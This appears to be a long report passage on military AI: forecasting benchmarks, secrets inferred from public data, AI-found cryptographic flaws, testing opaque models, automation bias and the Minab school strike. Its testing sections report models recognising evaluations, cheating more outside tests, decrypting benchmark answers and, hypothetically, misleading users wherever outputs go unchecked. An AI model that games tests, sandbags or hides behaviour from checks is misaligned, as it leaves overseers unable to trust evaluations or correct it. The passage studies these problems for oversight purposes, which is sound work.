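AI forecasters have improved quickly by this standard. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a Metaculus contest between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual AI system. A team of all 274 AI systems trailed the professionals by 12 points, so a ministry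 that bought an AI system without comparing it with others could get much worse forecasts than the ten best systems produced.

The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion in July from its own benchmark, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with outstanding forecasting records. De Neufville (2026), who had doubted a year earlier that AI could compete with the best human forecasters, now thinks it is close, as he writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, though he also works with an AI forecasting company. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained forecasters is now in serious doubt, although a tie does not refute it.

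Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, objects that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current prediction market price for some of its questions. By mid-August, none of the 527 forecasters tested, human or machine, had reliably beaten that price, so a forecaster could have scored well by copying it. Similarly, a model that reads an intelligence agency's reports and returns its analysts' consensus could build up a good record without telling the agency anything new.

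Forecasting contests also ask about events that leave a public record within months, such as how many cars a company will deliver. Decisions to go to war are rare, and governments try to hide them. The 2026 results support using AI for routine political and economic forecasts, but they give much weaker support to the 70 percent estimate in the hypothetical missile warning.

### Secrets pieced together from public facts

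Pruet and colleagues divide secrets into two kinds. Social secrets are about people, such as what ministers said about a war plan. Technological secrets are about the physical world, such as a trick in a weapon's design. Guards and locks protect a technological secret only until somebody else works it out. The British signals agency GCHQ discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years, but outside researchers later worked it out and published it. A capable model might work out other technological secrets without theft or spying.

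People's habits expose social secrets. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told Pruet and colleagues that enemies could find American forces "because we have patterns in the way we do operations". For example, a fuel contract, a road closure and a caterer's job advertisement, none of them secret, might together reveal when a missile unit will move.

Officials who clear documents one at a time will miss secrets that can be inferred only by combining them. A thousand harmless documents form almost 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three. An adversary who infers something from them can often check it easily, for example by pointing a satellite at a particular road on a particular day. The government may never learn that it lost the secret, because there was no break-in to detect.

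The Pentagon plans to use AI to decide what should be secret. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that in October Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial, to start within six months, using an Air Force system called the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME). Feinberg blamed current procedures for wrong classifications that trap data in separate systems. If the trial succeeds, ACME will become the single authoritative reference for all the department's original classification decisions, which specially designated officials have made until now.

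The Pentagon has a paper backlog of roughly 140 million pages. At two minutes a page, reviewing it would take one person about 2,600 years of full-time work. AI could wrongly release 14,000 pages even if it made that mistake on only one page in 10,000. Josh Wallin, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, told Lawrence that most of this information is probably not sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much. He also warned that AI might misclassify material faster than people do, and that an adversary could piece secrets together from declassified fragments. ACME could help prevent this by searching for revealing combinations before releasing anything, though the trial's reported aims do not include such a search.

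There is little public evidence on how well AI can infer military secrets. Pruet and colleagues leave open whether AI will shorten the time a secret lasts. The answer matters because the United States protects some information for 50 or 75 years, and weapon designs indefinitely.

### Weapons that outlast the forecasts behind them

Generous and colleagues argue that defence planning relies on keeping the pace at which a country develops weapons in step with the pace at which science gives its opponents ways to defeat those weapons. Construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031, and the class should serve until late this century. Planners therefore had to guess what opponents would be able to detect decades from now.

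To show how wrong such guesses can be, Generous and colleagues imagine an analyst around 2010 or 2015 who projects past progress forward:

- At the rate of progress between 1994 and 2016, predictions of protein structure would have reached the accuracy of the AI system AlphaFold in the 2070s.
- One AI weather model ran 45,000 times as fast as traditional simulations. With computing speed doubling every 18 months, that gain would have taken 23 years, until about 2045.
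- Researchers were finding about 2,500 stable new materials a year, so the nearly 400,000 that AI identified would have taken 160 years.

AI had done all three by about 2023. Pruet and colleagues apply the same reasoning to submarines, which are valuable because they are hard to find. If AI sped up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030, the field would make a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the last of the twelve Columbia-class submarines had first deployed.

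These examples are less representative than they look. Generous and colleagues chose them in hindsight and did not list fields where AI had changed little. All three fields also had plenty of data. The tenfold speed-up in undersea sensing is an assumption, not an estimate. Pruet and colleagues also quote Kapoor and Narayanan's warning that AI could slow science down if better predictions lead researchers to use flawed theories for longer.

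But even a much smaller speed-up can be a problem for planners. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each decade that somebody finds a reliable way to detect submarines. A class of submarines that serves for five decades then has a 59 percent chance of staying hidden throughout. If AI raises the chance of discovery to 20 percent a decade, the chance of staying hidden falls to 33 percent. Generous and colleagues recommend developing a wide variety of weapons so that one discovery cannot defeat them all, but they admit that this could start an arms race.

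### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Generous and colleagues expected mass searches by AI to produce results in fields including code-breaking. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that tests of their unreleased models had exposed weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. Each company made its discovery independently. Because the flaws lie in the mathematics itself, they were there long before anyone noticed them. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and that there was no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods.

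Officials had already reacted. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), US agencies said on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current cryptography. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, told operators of the most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. It warned that adversaries were already storing encrypted messages to read later. In June, President Trump had set deadlines of 2030 and later for the government's most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended. This fits the Los Alamos argument, since the June timetable already looked too slow six months later.

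As far as the public record shows, the US government learned of a strategic weakness because two companies chose to report it. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) notes that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew. If a laboratory in a rival country had made the discovery, it might have told only its own government.

Secrecy prevents everyone except the companies and the NSA from checking such a claim. A bank deciding how much to spend on new encryption must trust the government or rely on rumours. Soghoian reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that P-256, a method used across much of the internet, had been "broken". Schneier added that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. For example, an attack that cuts the work of breaking a code from 2^128 steps to 2^100 makes it 268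 million times easier but still impractical. An official could not see such an attack demonstrated and would have to rely on mathematicians to check the argument.

A separate discovery shows how checking works in the open. On 30 November Anthropic published research on weaknesses in lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. Three days later NIST (2026), the US agency that sets those standards, said it had assessed the results and remained confident in the standards. It may have had longer to assess them, because Anthropic had shown the work to the government and outside cryptographers before publishing it. But *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. Nobody can easily check that judgement, because it is a forecast of what later models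 will find.

The government may restrict this research. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* describes possible rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography and make it harder for commercial AI users to find weaknesses. Soghoian, citing Reuters, writes that the NSA has already halted such work at the companies. These rules could keep dangerous methods from criminals. But they would leave fewer people able to check what AI finds, and they would not apply to laboratories abroad.

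### What would settle the question

The cryptography case strongly supports part of the adoption view, because a country that does not run such searches may not learn what its rivals have found. Generous and colleagues argue that no theory can predict what 100,000 AI agents would discover, so the only way to find out is to try. They want a national "AI Factory for Defense Science", which would probably benefit their own laboratory. Pruet co-wrote both this paper and the OpenAI paper, so the two are not independent support.

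People who hold the restraint view can accept using AI to search for flaws in ciphers, because a person can check the result before anyone acts. They would object to relying on AI to decide whether to start a war, because that decision is among the hardest to check. This objection would weaken only if a model built a long record of accurate forecasts in real crises, which are rare.

On the AI-threat view, a model could also learn which of its outputs people check. In the invented example, it could be careful with the important 200 and mislead its users in the rest. Staff would then need random checks that the model could not predict and a way to protect the list of outputs they had chosen.

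The cryptography case also supports the institutional view, because much work remained after the weaknesses were found. Otto reports that the NSA has told operators to inventory the cryptography they use and to plan for equipment they cannot update. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that armed forces unable to absorb AI are like a person at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut".

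Governments could settle some of these disagreements with tests. An agency could have models and analysts independently make sealed forecasts on several hundred real intelligence questions, then score both. To measure how well a model can infer secrets, the agency could give it only public documents and have cleared staff compare its guesses with secrets they know. The staff would have to count the wrong guesses too, because a model that makes enough guesses will get some right by chance.

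Tests of unfamiliar campaign plans would be less conclusive. A war game can show whether a plan beats the opponent that the game's designers imagined, but a real opponent may behave differently.

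## Can an opaque system be tested well enough to trust?

People's trust in a model that writes campaign plans has to rest mostly on how it behaves, because they cannot read the model the way they can read a plan before trying it in a war game.

### Why nobody can read a trained network

Most modern AI runs on neural networks, which turn an input into an output through many steps of simple arithmetic. A network trained to detect missile launchers starts with the brightness of each pixel in an image. Its first layer multiplies those values by numbers called weights and adds up the results. The next layer does the same to those totals with different weights. After many layers, the network outputs a single number, such as 0.92 for "launcher".

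Developers set the weights through training rather than choosing each one. They start with random weights, show the network an image, compare its output with the correct answer, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this over a huge number of examples. Language models learn in a similar way by predicting the next word, and large ones have many billions of weights.

If a programmer had written a rule that raises an alert when three launchers leave a base within an hour, an officer could find that line of code and dispute it, but a neural network has no such line. Anyone with a copy of the network can read its weights, but even reading all 100 billion would not explain why the model in the hypothetical missile warning estimated the chance of an attack at 70 percent. Each weight affects a vast number of outputs, and few mean anything by themselves.

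Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but the text can leave out what influenced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found that how closely the reasoning matches the answer depends partly on how a hint about the preferred answer reaches the model. If the intelligence file included a general's remark that he expected an attack, the remark might raise the model's estimate of the likelihood of one without appearing in the explanation.

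Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to how it reached its answer. A model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to write acceptable reasoning regardless of what produced the answer. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a 2026 overview, reports that Anthropic accidentally let the written reasoning of two models affect their training in about 7.8 percent of episodes.

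Staff can learn more by experiment. They could delete the fuel deliveries from the file and run the model again to see whether its estimate falls from 70 percent to 45, which nobody can do with a human analyst's memory. But if two reports each suffice to keep the estimate high, deleting only one changes nothing, so both look irrelevant. Staff can't test every combination of deletions in the eight minutes the commander has, because a file with 40 facts has about a trillion of them.

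### What interpretability could show by 2026

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a network. Their simplest tool is the probe, a small program that learns to predict something from the intermediate numbers a network computes. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes on each of six models predicted better than chance whether a prompt came from a test or from ordinary use. A probe can find such a pattern even if the model doesn't use it.

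Steering changes a model's intermediate numbers to see how they affect its behavior. Researchers trained a model to write a certain kind of programming note only when it classified its situation as a test. Steering it towards "real use" then made it write these notes less often, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). The researchers could tell that the method worked because they had planted the habit themselves, but nobody has a list of the habits that a commercial model picked up by accident.

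A newer method uses one language model to describe another's internal computations in words. When Anthropic tried this on its Mythos model, the method produced sentences such as "this appears to be a simulated AI safety evaluation" in cases where Mythos's own reasoning gave no hint that it suspected a test. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* points out that the translating model may invent details and is equally opaque.

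By late 2026, researchers could use these tools to answer some narrow questions they had thought of in advance, but not to fully explain an estimate of 70 percent or establish that a model has no dangerous tendencies. The tools also require access to a model's internal workings, which outsiders do not have for the leading closed models, as Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) note in *EvalDetectBench*. An agency that can only send questions to a vendor's model has to judge it by its answers.

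### What a clean test record establishes

Engineers have long certified machines by running them many times and counting the failures. Suppose a target-recognition system completes 1,000 independent trials without a failure. Its true failure rate, *p*, could still be above zero, because a system that rarely fails will sometimes get through 1,000 trials by luck. The chance of that is (1 − *p*)^1,000, which equals 5 percent when *p* is about 0.3 percent.

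Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. After *n* trials without a failure, they can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*.

| Independent trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures that rate would cause in 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

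The last column is an upper limit, not a forecast, since the system might never fail. Whether that limit is good enough depends on the job and on the alternative. An office that sorts documents could tolerate 300 mistakes in 100,000, but 300 attacks on the wrong target would be a catastrophe. If soldiers in the same trials chose the wrong target 2 percent of the time, though, a machine with 1,000 error-free trials would very probably be better than they are. Supporters of the precision argument want armies to make this comparison.

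The rule assumes that the trials are independent, and it can understate the risk of failure when they aren't. If testers write 100 scenarios and run ten nearly identical versions of each, they may learn little more than 100 trials would have told them, and the limit rises towards 3 percent. The results also apply only to the version tested. Hegseth wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of release. To complete 300,000 trials in that time, testers would have to run and judge 10,000 a day.

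### Why war is unlike the test

The arithmetic also depends on the system meeting the same mix of conditions in use as in the trials. That is reasonable to assume for a machine that sorts post, but in war an opponent looks for the conditions in which the machine fails.

Suppose a recognition system never fails in any condition its testers tried, but fails 20 percent of the time when launchers carry a new kind of camouflage netting. If the netting appears in 2 percent of cases, the system makes 400 mistakes in 100,000 uses, more than the 300 that its error-free tests seemed to set as the upper limit. Then the opponent notices and buys more netting. Once half of the launchers carry it, the same software makes 10,000 mistakes in 100,000 uses.

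Testers should hire people to play the opponent, but those people share a culture, a budget and often a building with the designers, so they may not think as a real opponent would. A real opponent may also have corrupted the data the model learned from.

### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a rifle, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. Researchers call a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use "evaluation awareness."

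Li and colleagues, from the research programme LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, showed 12 models 746 records of AI at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which came from tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three closed model families, the newest model scored highest. The experiment shows how well models can identify tests when asked. It does not show that they do this unprompted or change their behaviour as a result. The real-use records also came from public sources, so they may not resemble a company's actual traffic and are even less likely to resemble an army's.

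How often models mention, unprompted, that they might be being tested depends heavily on the test. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research gave a rate of 1 to 2 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 percent for later experimental models. But Li and colleagues note that Apollo had earlier seen Sonnet 3.7 do so in up to a third of runs in one set of tests.

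A drop in how often a model mentions being tested is also ambiguous. According to the trade news site Forkast, Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned alignment tests in 16 percent of samples, down from 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may recognise fewer tests, or it may recognise just as many and mention them less often. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to near American levels within months. A rival's generals may therefore be trusting test results that are as misleading as anyone else's.

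The findings on whether recognition changes behaviour conflict:

- Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from thinking about tests, and in some cases it became more likely to misbehave, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026).
- *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing such thoughts had at most small effects on the answers of models whose weights are public.
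- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use.

Hsu and Arnesen, writing for OpenAI, offer a possible explanation. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. A correct description shifted its results substantially, and a false one shifted them in the opposite direction. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrong also had the largest gaps between tests and real use. If they are right, a test partly measures how well the model guesses what the examiner wants, and the results could make the model look worse or better than it is.

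Newer models may not follow the same pattern. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment built to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when told at the start of the instructions that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. Fable 5.2 hardly cheated in most of the other traps, but it exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task. peralice calls these few days' results very tentative, but they show how a model could appear honest in tests designed to tempt it and still cheat more often in ordinary work.

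Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internals to study its Mythos 5.2 model. It linked the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice the model made in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company did not report whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. A buyer would need both facts to correct the model's test score.

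A clean test result can be much weaker evidence of safety when a model recognises that it is being tested. In a hypothetical case, officials think there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a dangerous habit. If the model cannot recognise tests, and testing catches the habit nine times out of ten, a clean result lowers their estimate to about 1 percent. If it recognises most tests and hides the habit, so that testing catches it only two times in ten, a clean result lowers the estimate only to about 8 percent. Running more tests of the same kind would not help much, because the model would recognise most of those too.

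Some evaluators have reached this point with real models. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo did not fully assess Claude Opus 4.6 because the model recognised so many of the tests as tests that the results meant little. In a separate test of web research, the same model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers, according to Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026).

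The most promising remedy is to build tests from records of real use. In *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, OpenAI takes recent conversations with users, removes identifying details and has the new model continue them. Models could barely distinguish tests made with an earlier version of this method from real use. An army could build similar tests from records of past exercises and operations. This would work much better for a supply-planning system, which does similar work every week, than for a system that advises on nuclear crises, which are rare.

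### The double black box

An agency's staff may know how weak a test was, but outsiders may never find out. The American law professor Ashley Deeks calls an opaque model inside a secret institution a "double black box". In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, she argues that classification already keeps the public from seeing how national security agencies make decisions, and that when agencies use AI, their officials cannot fully see how those decisions are made either.

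Government lawyers are often the only people outside the chain of command who review a secret operation before it happens. Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from Deeks's 2025 book, describes how AI makes that review harder. Lawyers can ask an official which facts she relied on, but they cannot question an algorithm that way. They will struggle to trace what data a contractor used to train it, and so whether anyone collected some of that data without a legally required warrant. Some laws also assume that a person makes a certain judgement, and lawyers must decide whether a machine may make it instead. Engineers with no legal training set part of the policy when they choose which outcomes the software should favour.

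Legislators already have trouble getting access to secret programmes, and more trouble understanding the technical ones. Judges see few such cases, usually defer to the executive, and depend on what agencies tell them. In one case that didn't involve AI, the intelligence director's office misunderstood how the National Security Agency's surveillance tools worked and misdescribed them to the court that oversees them. Deeks expects errors like this to become common. When a strike goes wrong, secrecy may hide which agency carried it out, and the software makes it unclear whether the operator, the agency or the vendor was at fault.

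Most of this is a prediction, and Deeks gives few examples of AI already concealing a violation. Software could even make oversight easier. An agency can store every input and output and rerun a disputed decision years later, whereas officials forget or misremember meetings. But the records only help if somebody independent has the clearance, skill and legal right to examine them.

Deeks therefore wants Congress to regulate high-risk uses with a law modelled on the one for covert action, require reports, and perhaps create a joint committee on AI with permanent expert staff. She also counts allies and technology companies as informal checks, because agencies need their help. The Anthropic dispute partly supports her, because the company's refusal brought the question of AI surveillance before open courts, but it also showed that a company can suffer losses for acting as a check.

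### Vendors and the state's own testers

A government that buys its models relies on the vendor for much of what it knows about them. The vendor holds the training data, the results of failed tests and the best tools for looking inside the models. Csernatoni (2026), in *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*, argues that AI companies have considerable power to define both the risks and the terms on which others examine them. Her main example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could have seen its agents' unauthorised messages from May onward, but nobody there understood what they meant until a security alert in July. Outside investigators could examine only what the company allowed.

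This is a problem even when the vendor is frank. By the end of August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in its own models from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests. An agency that had bought a model because of the earlier rating had no comparable evidence of its own to question either rating. According to the Miller Center, contractors on projects such as Maven were less frank, and reportedly sold the Pentagon unremarkable products by describing them in military language. US freedom of information law does not apply to contractors, so journalists cannot easily check such claims.

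The state could run its own tests. The Pentagon has an office for this, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983 so that someone other than the buyers would judge whether weapons work. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 staff to 46, saying that many of its functions were redundant. The armed services' own agencies still run most trials, but the cut reduced the group that could tell a service its trials were too easy, just before the Pentagon began adopting models whose trials are unusually hard to design.

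More than a year later, Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner wrote in their foreword to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues that the government still lacked a dedicated, independent capacity to test AI, either alone or as part of larger systems. They think building that capacity is a better investment than deploying AI faster. Trump's June memorandum ordered a test range and common methods, but the range will also need people who can tell when a model is behaving differently because it is being tested.

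### Trusting a model as a handler trusts a dog

Wood (2026) argues in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that trust does not require transparency, since commanders already rely on soldiers whose brains nobody can read. He compares AI with the combat dogs that armies have used for generations. A handler cannot explain what happens in her dog's head, but after months together she senses when it is about to misbehave, and she is responsible for what it does once she lets it off the leash.

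Wood proposes that the people who will use a military AI help train it and try hard to trick or break it. They would also go into the field with it and stay involved when technicians repair it. He thinks this familiarity would give them better instincts about when the system is likely to fail than a technical explanation could, and that those instincts would be fast enough to use in battle. This is more practical than waiting for science to explain neural networks, and it gives one named person both the duty and the knowledge to say no.

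The analogy has limits, several of which Wood points out himself. A dog that panics bites one person, while a fault in a networked model can affect many weapons at once. A handler can see the fear or excitement that makes a dog err, but a model may err because of jamming or poisoned data, with no outward sign. Wood also concedes in a footnote that pet owners, despite their trust, do not always predict their animals' behavior better than experts do.

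In the early 1900s, a Berlin teacher named Wilhelm von Osten sincerely believed that his horse, Clever Hans, could do arithmetic, because it tapped out correct answers with its hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was watching his questioners and stopped tapping when they unconsciously relaxed. Hans could not answer correctly when the questioner did not know the answer. Von Osten's years with the horse had made him confident in his mistake, and it took a controlled experiment to reveal it. A model that responds to signs of what its examiner wants could mislead its handler in the same way.

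Two practical difficulties seem more serious than any difference between animals and machines. The vendor finishes training a commercial model before the army buys it, so handlers could at best join in later adjustments for military use. Under Hegseth's timetable, a model could also be replaced before its handler has got to know it, whereas a dog remains the same dog for its whole career. Wood's approach would work best for a stable system that does one job often and whose mistakes show quickly, such as a robot that clears mines. It would work less well for a system that advises on whether a rival is bluffing, because its handler might serve for twenty years without learning whether her instincts were right.

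### Experiments that could narrow the disagreement

Governments could measure how good their testers are. One team would secretly plant 20 dangerous habits in copies of a model, some of them set to disappear whenever the model detects a test. A second team, not told what to look for, would have 30 days to find them. Finding 18 would support the adoption view that quick testing can be good enough, while finding five would be a strong reason to slow down. A high score would be weaker evidence than a low one, because planted habits may be easier to find than those that arise by accident.

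An agency could also compare a system's error rate in trials with its rate over six months of real work, starting with tasks whose results people can check, such as translation. For weapons, the nearest equivalent is a large exercise in which the opposing side may use any deception it likes and earns a reward for every failure it causes. If error rates stayed within the limits set in the trials, even in such exercises, this would not affect the moral case for restraint, but it would somewhat weaken the practical one.

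Wood's claim can also be tested in a trial. Handlers who had worked with a system for months, engineers who had built it, and officers who had only read the test report would each predict which of 500 new cases it would fail on. If the handlers did best, armies would have good reason to train more of them. Repeating the trial a week after the vendor replaced the model would show how much the handlers' familiarity with the old one still helped.

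## Does human approval still mean human control?

When a government cannot test an AI system thoroughly, it usually promises that a person will have to approve each of the system's recommendations. This safeguard works only if that person can recognise a bad recommendation and refuse it. People can lose that ability gradually, without anyone deciding that a machine should take over.

### How authority passes to a machine

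*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay from the US National Defense University, describes how people can lose control while still giving approval. At first, software finds patterns and makes suggestions, and an officer decides. As the software improves, it filters the information and ranks the options before she sees them, and the pace of operations leaves her little time to think. She still has the authority to decide, but in practice she has become a supervisor. With even more capable systems, people have most of their influence earlier, when they design the software and authorise its use. Good performance contributes to this shift because people question a tool less once it has worked well many times.

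Filtering alone can shift a lot of authority to software. Suppose a targeting system finds 1,000 possible sites and shows an officer the 50 it ranks highest. She approves 45 and rejects five. The record will show that a person decided on every strike and turned down one proposal in ten. But the software set aside 950 sites that she never saw, and with different settings it might have shown her a different 50.

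Annett and Giordano also warn that commanders may judge the results of a strike with the same data that led to it. If an old record lists a warehouse as a barracks, a damage report based on that record will list a destroyed barracks. Commanders will then choose the next targets as if the strike had succeeded.

The essay gives no measurements, and its argument depends on officers trusting software more than they should. Researchers have tested that directly.

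### Experiments on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to judge whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person completed ten rounds, with seven or ten seconds in each to look at a partly hidden aircraft. They gave an answer and then, in most rounds, received a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendations were randomly right or wrong.

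People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds in which they received a recommendation. When the advice came from an AI, those who knew least about AI had a 20 percent chance of switching. The chance was 25 percent for people with some background in AI and 16 percent for those with the most. A little knowledge seems to make people more willing to follow an AI's advice. However, these figures include people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure reliance on advice rather than mistakes.

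In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or under and had attended university. They counted mistakes only in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against a guide.

| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
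| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Rounds in which people switched to a wrong AI answer, out of all easier rounds with AI advice | 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) | 20 of 516 (3.9%) |
| Estimated chance of switching to the AI's answer when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The cadets' training may explain part of the gap. But the civilians' practice scores were close to chance, so they had more reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, though they surveyed the two groups three years apart.

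Kahn and colleagues also report a probably inflated figure for distrust, that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds. This would make distrust a far bigger problem than misplaced trust. But if the AI was right in about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, the 229 reported rejections would mean that cadets rejected correct advice almost 90 percent of the time they received it. The count probably includes many rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

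Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their minds when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested and trained (8.5 percent) as when it was described as still in testing (4.6 percent). Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible if the description is accurate. In this experiment, the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right, yet it was enough to change some cadets' minds.

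The participants' task was also easier than an officer's in war in two ways. They committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer using a targeting system usually sees the recommendation first. They also never faced a case where the software failed to mention something they needed to notice.

### When crews trusted or overruled the machine

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to faults in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly from enemy aircraft. People also made mistakes, and the established practice was to default to the automated settings. The crews' tendency to trust the machine therefore came partly from how the army had set up their work.

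Overruling a machine can be just as deadly. Kahn and colleagues write that before the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. All 290 people on board died. Operators need evidence of when the machine is likely to be wrong, because telling them to be more sceptical would not have helped in that case.

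### The Iran war and the Minab school

US and Israeli forces attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System. The White House reported that US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets after 38 days.

Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that during the war Maven combined intelligence from many sources, identified the unit best placed to strike each target, and proposed weapons and a direction of attack. A commander could choose a target and the means of attacking it by clicking on a screen. Anthropic's Claude, which Maven had included since late 2024, helped to list targets by type and rank them by importance. After a strike, the system could review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes,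 the loop that Annett and Giordano worry about.

On the first morning, at least one US missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Reported deaths range from 156 to at least 175, most of them children. The building had once been part of a military base.

Official accounts of the strike changed. On 7 March Trump said it was "done by Iran", according to ProPublica. The next day the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school. The United States was the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Hegseth said the Pentagon was still investigating, and Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, declined to say whether AI had played a role.

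Anonymous officials at first blamed people for the deadly strike on a school in Iran. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* relied on such sources, and Klare cites a New York Times report from 11 March in which officials called the strike "human error in wartime". US intelligence maps had never recorded that the building had become a school. But Klare also describes a preliminary Central Command assessment that the site had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.

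Later reports attributed a larger role to AI. In September, Bloomberg described an unreleased Pentagon review that blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), published in a newsletter hostile to the administration. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg as reporting that Maven had recommended the site. The Decoder reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a person made the final decision.

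Most of these accounts are compatible. People failed to correct an old record, the software turned that record into a recommendation, and a person may then have approved it without learning that the record was out of date. Palantir could be right that Maven worked as designed. The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had also scrapped a records database and cut key staff whose job was to protect civilians.

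The Pentagon had still not published its findings by 26 November. Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. The public does not know who approved the strike, how long that person had to decide, whether the screen showed how old the information was, or whether anyone objected. These facts matter more for judging human control than whether a person clicked the last button.

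### How much time an approver had

If one person had approved all 1,000 targets on the first day, working all 24 hours, they would have had about 1.4 minutes for each. Spending an hour on each target would have taken 42 people working around the clock, or 125 working eight-hour shifts.

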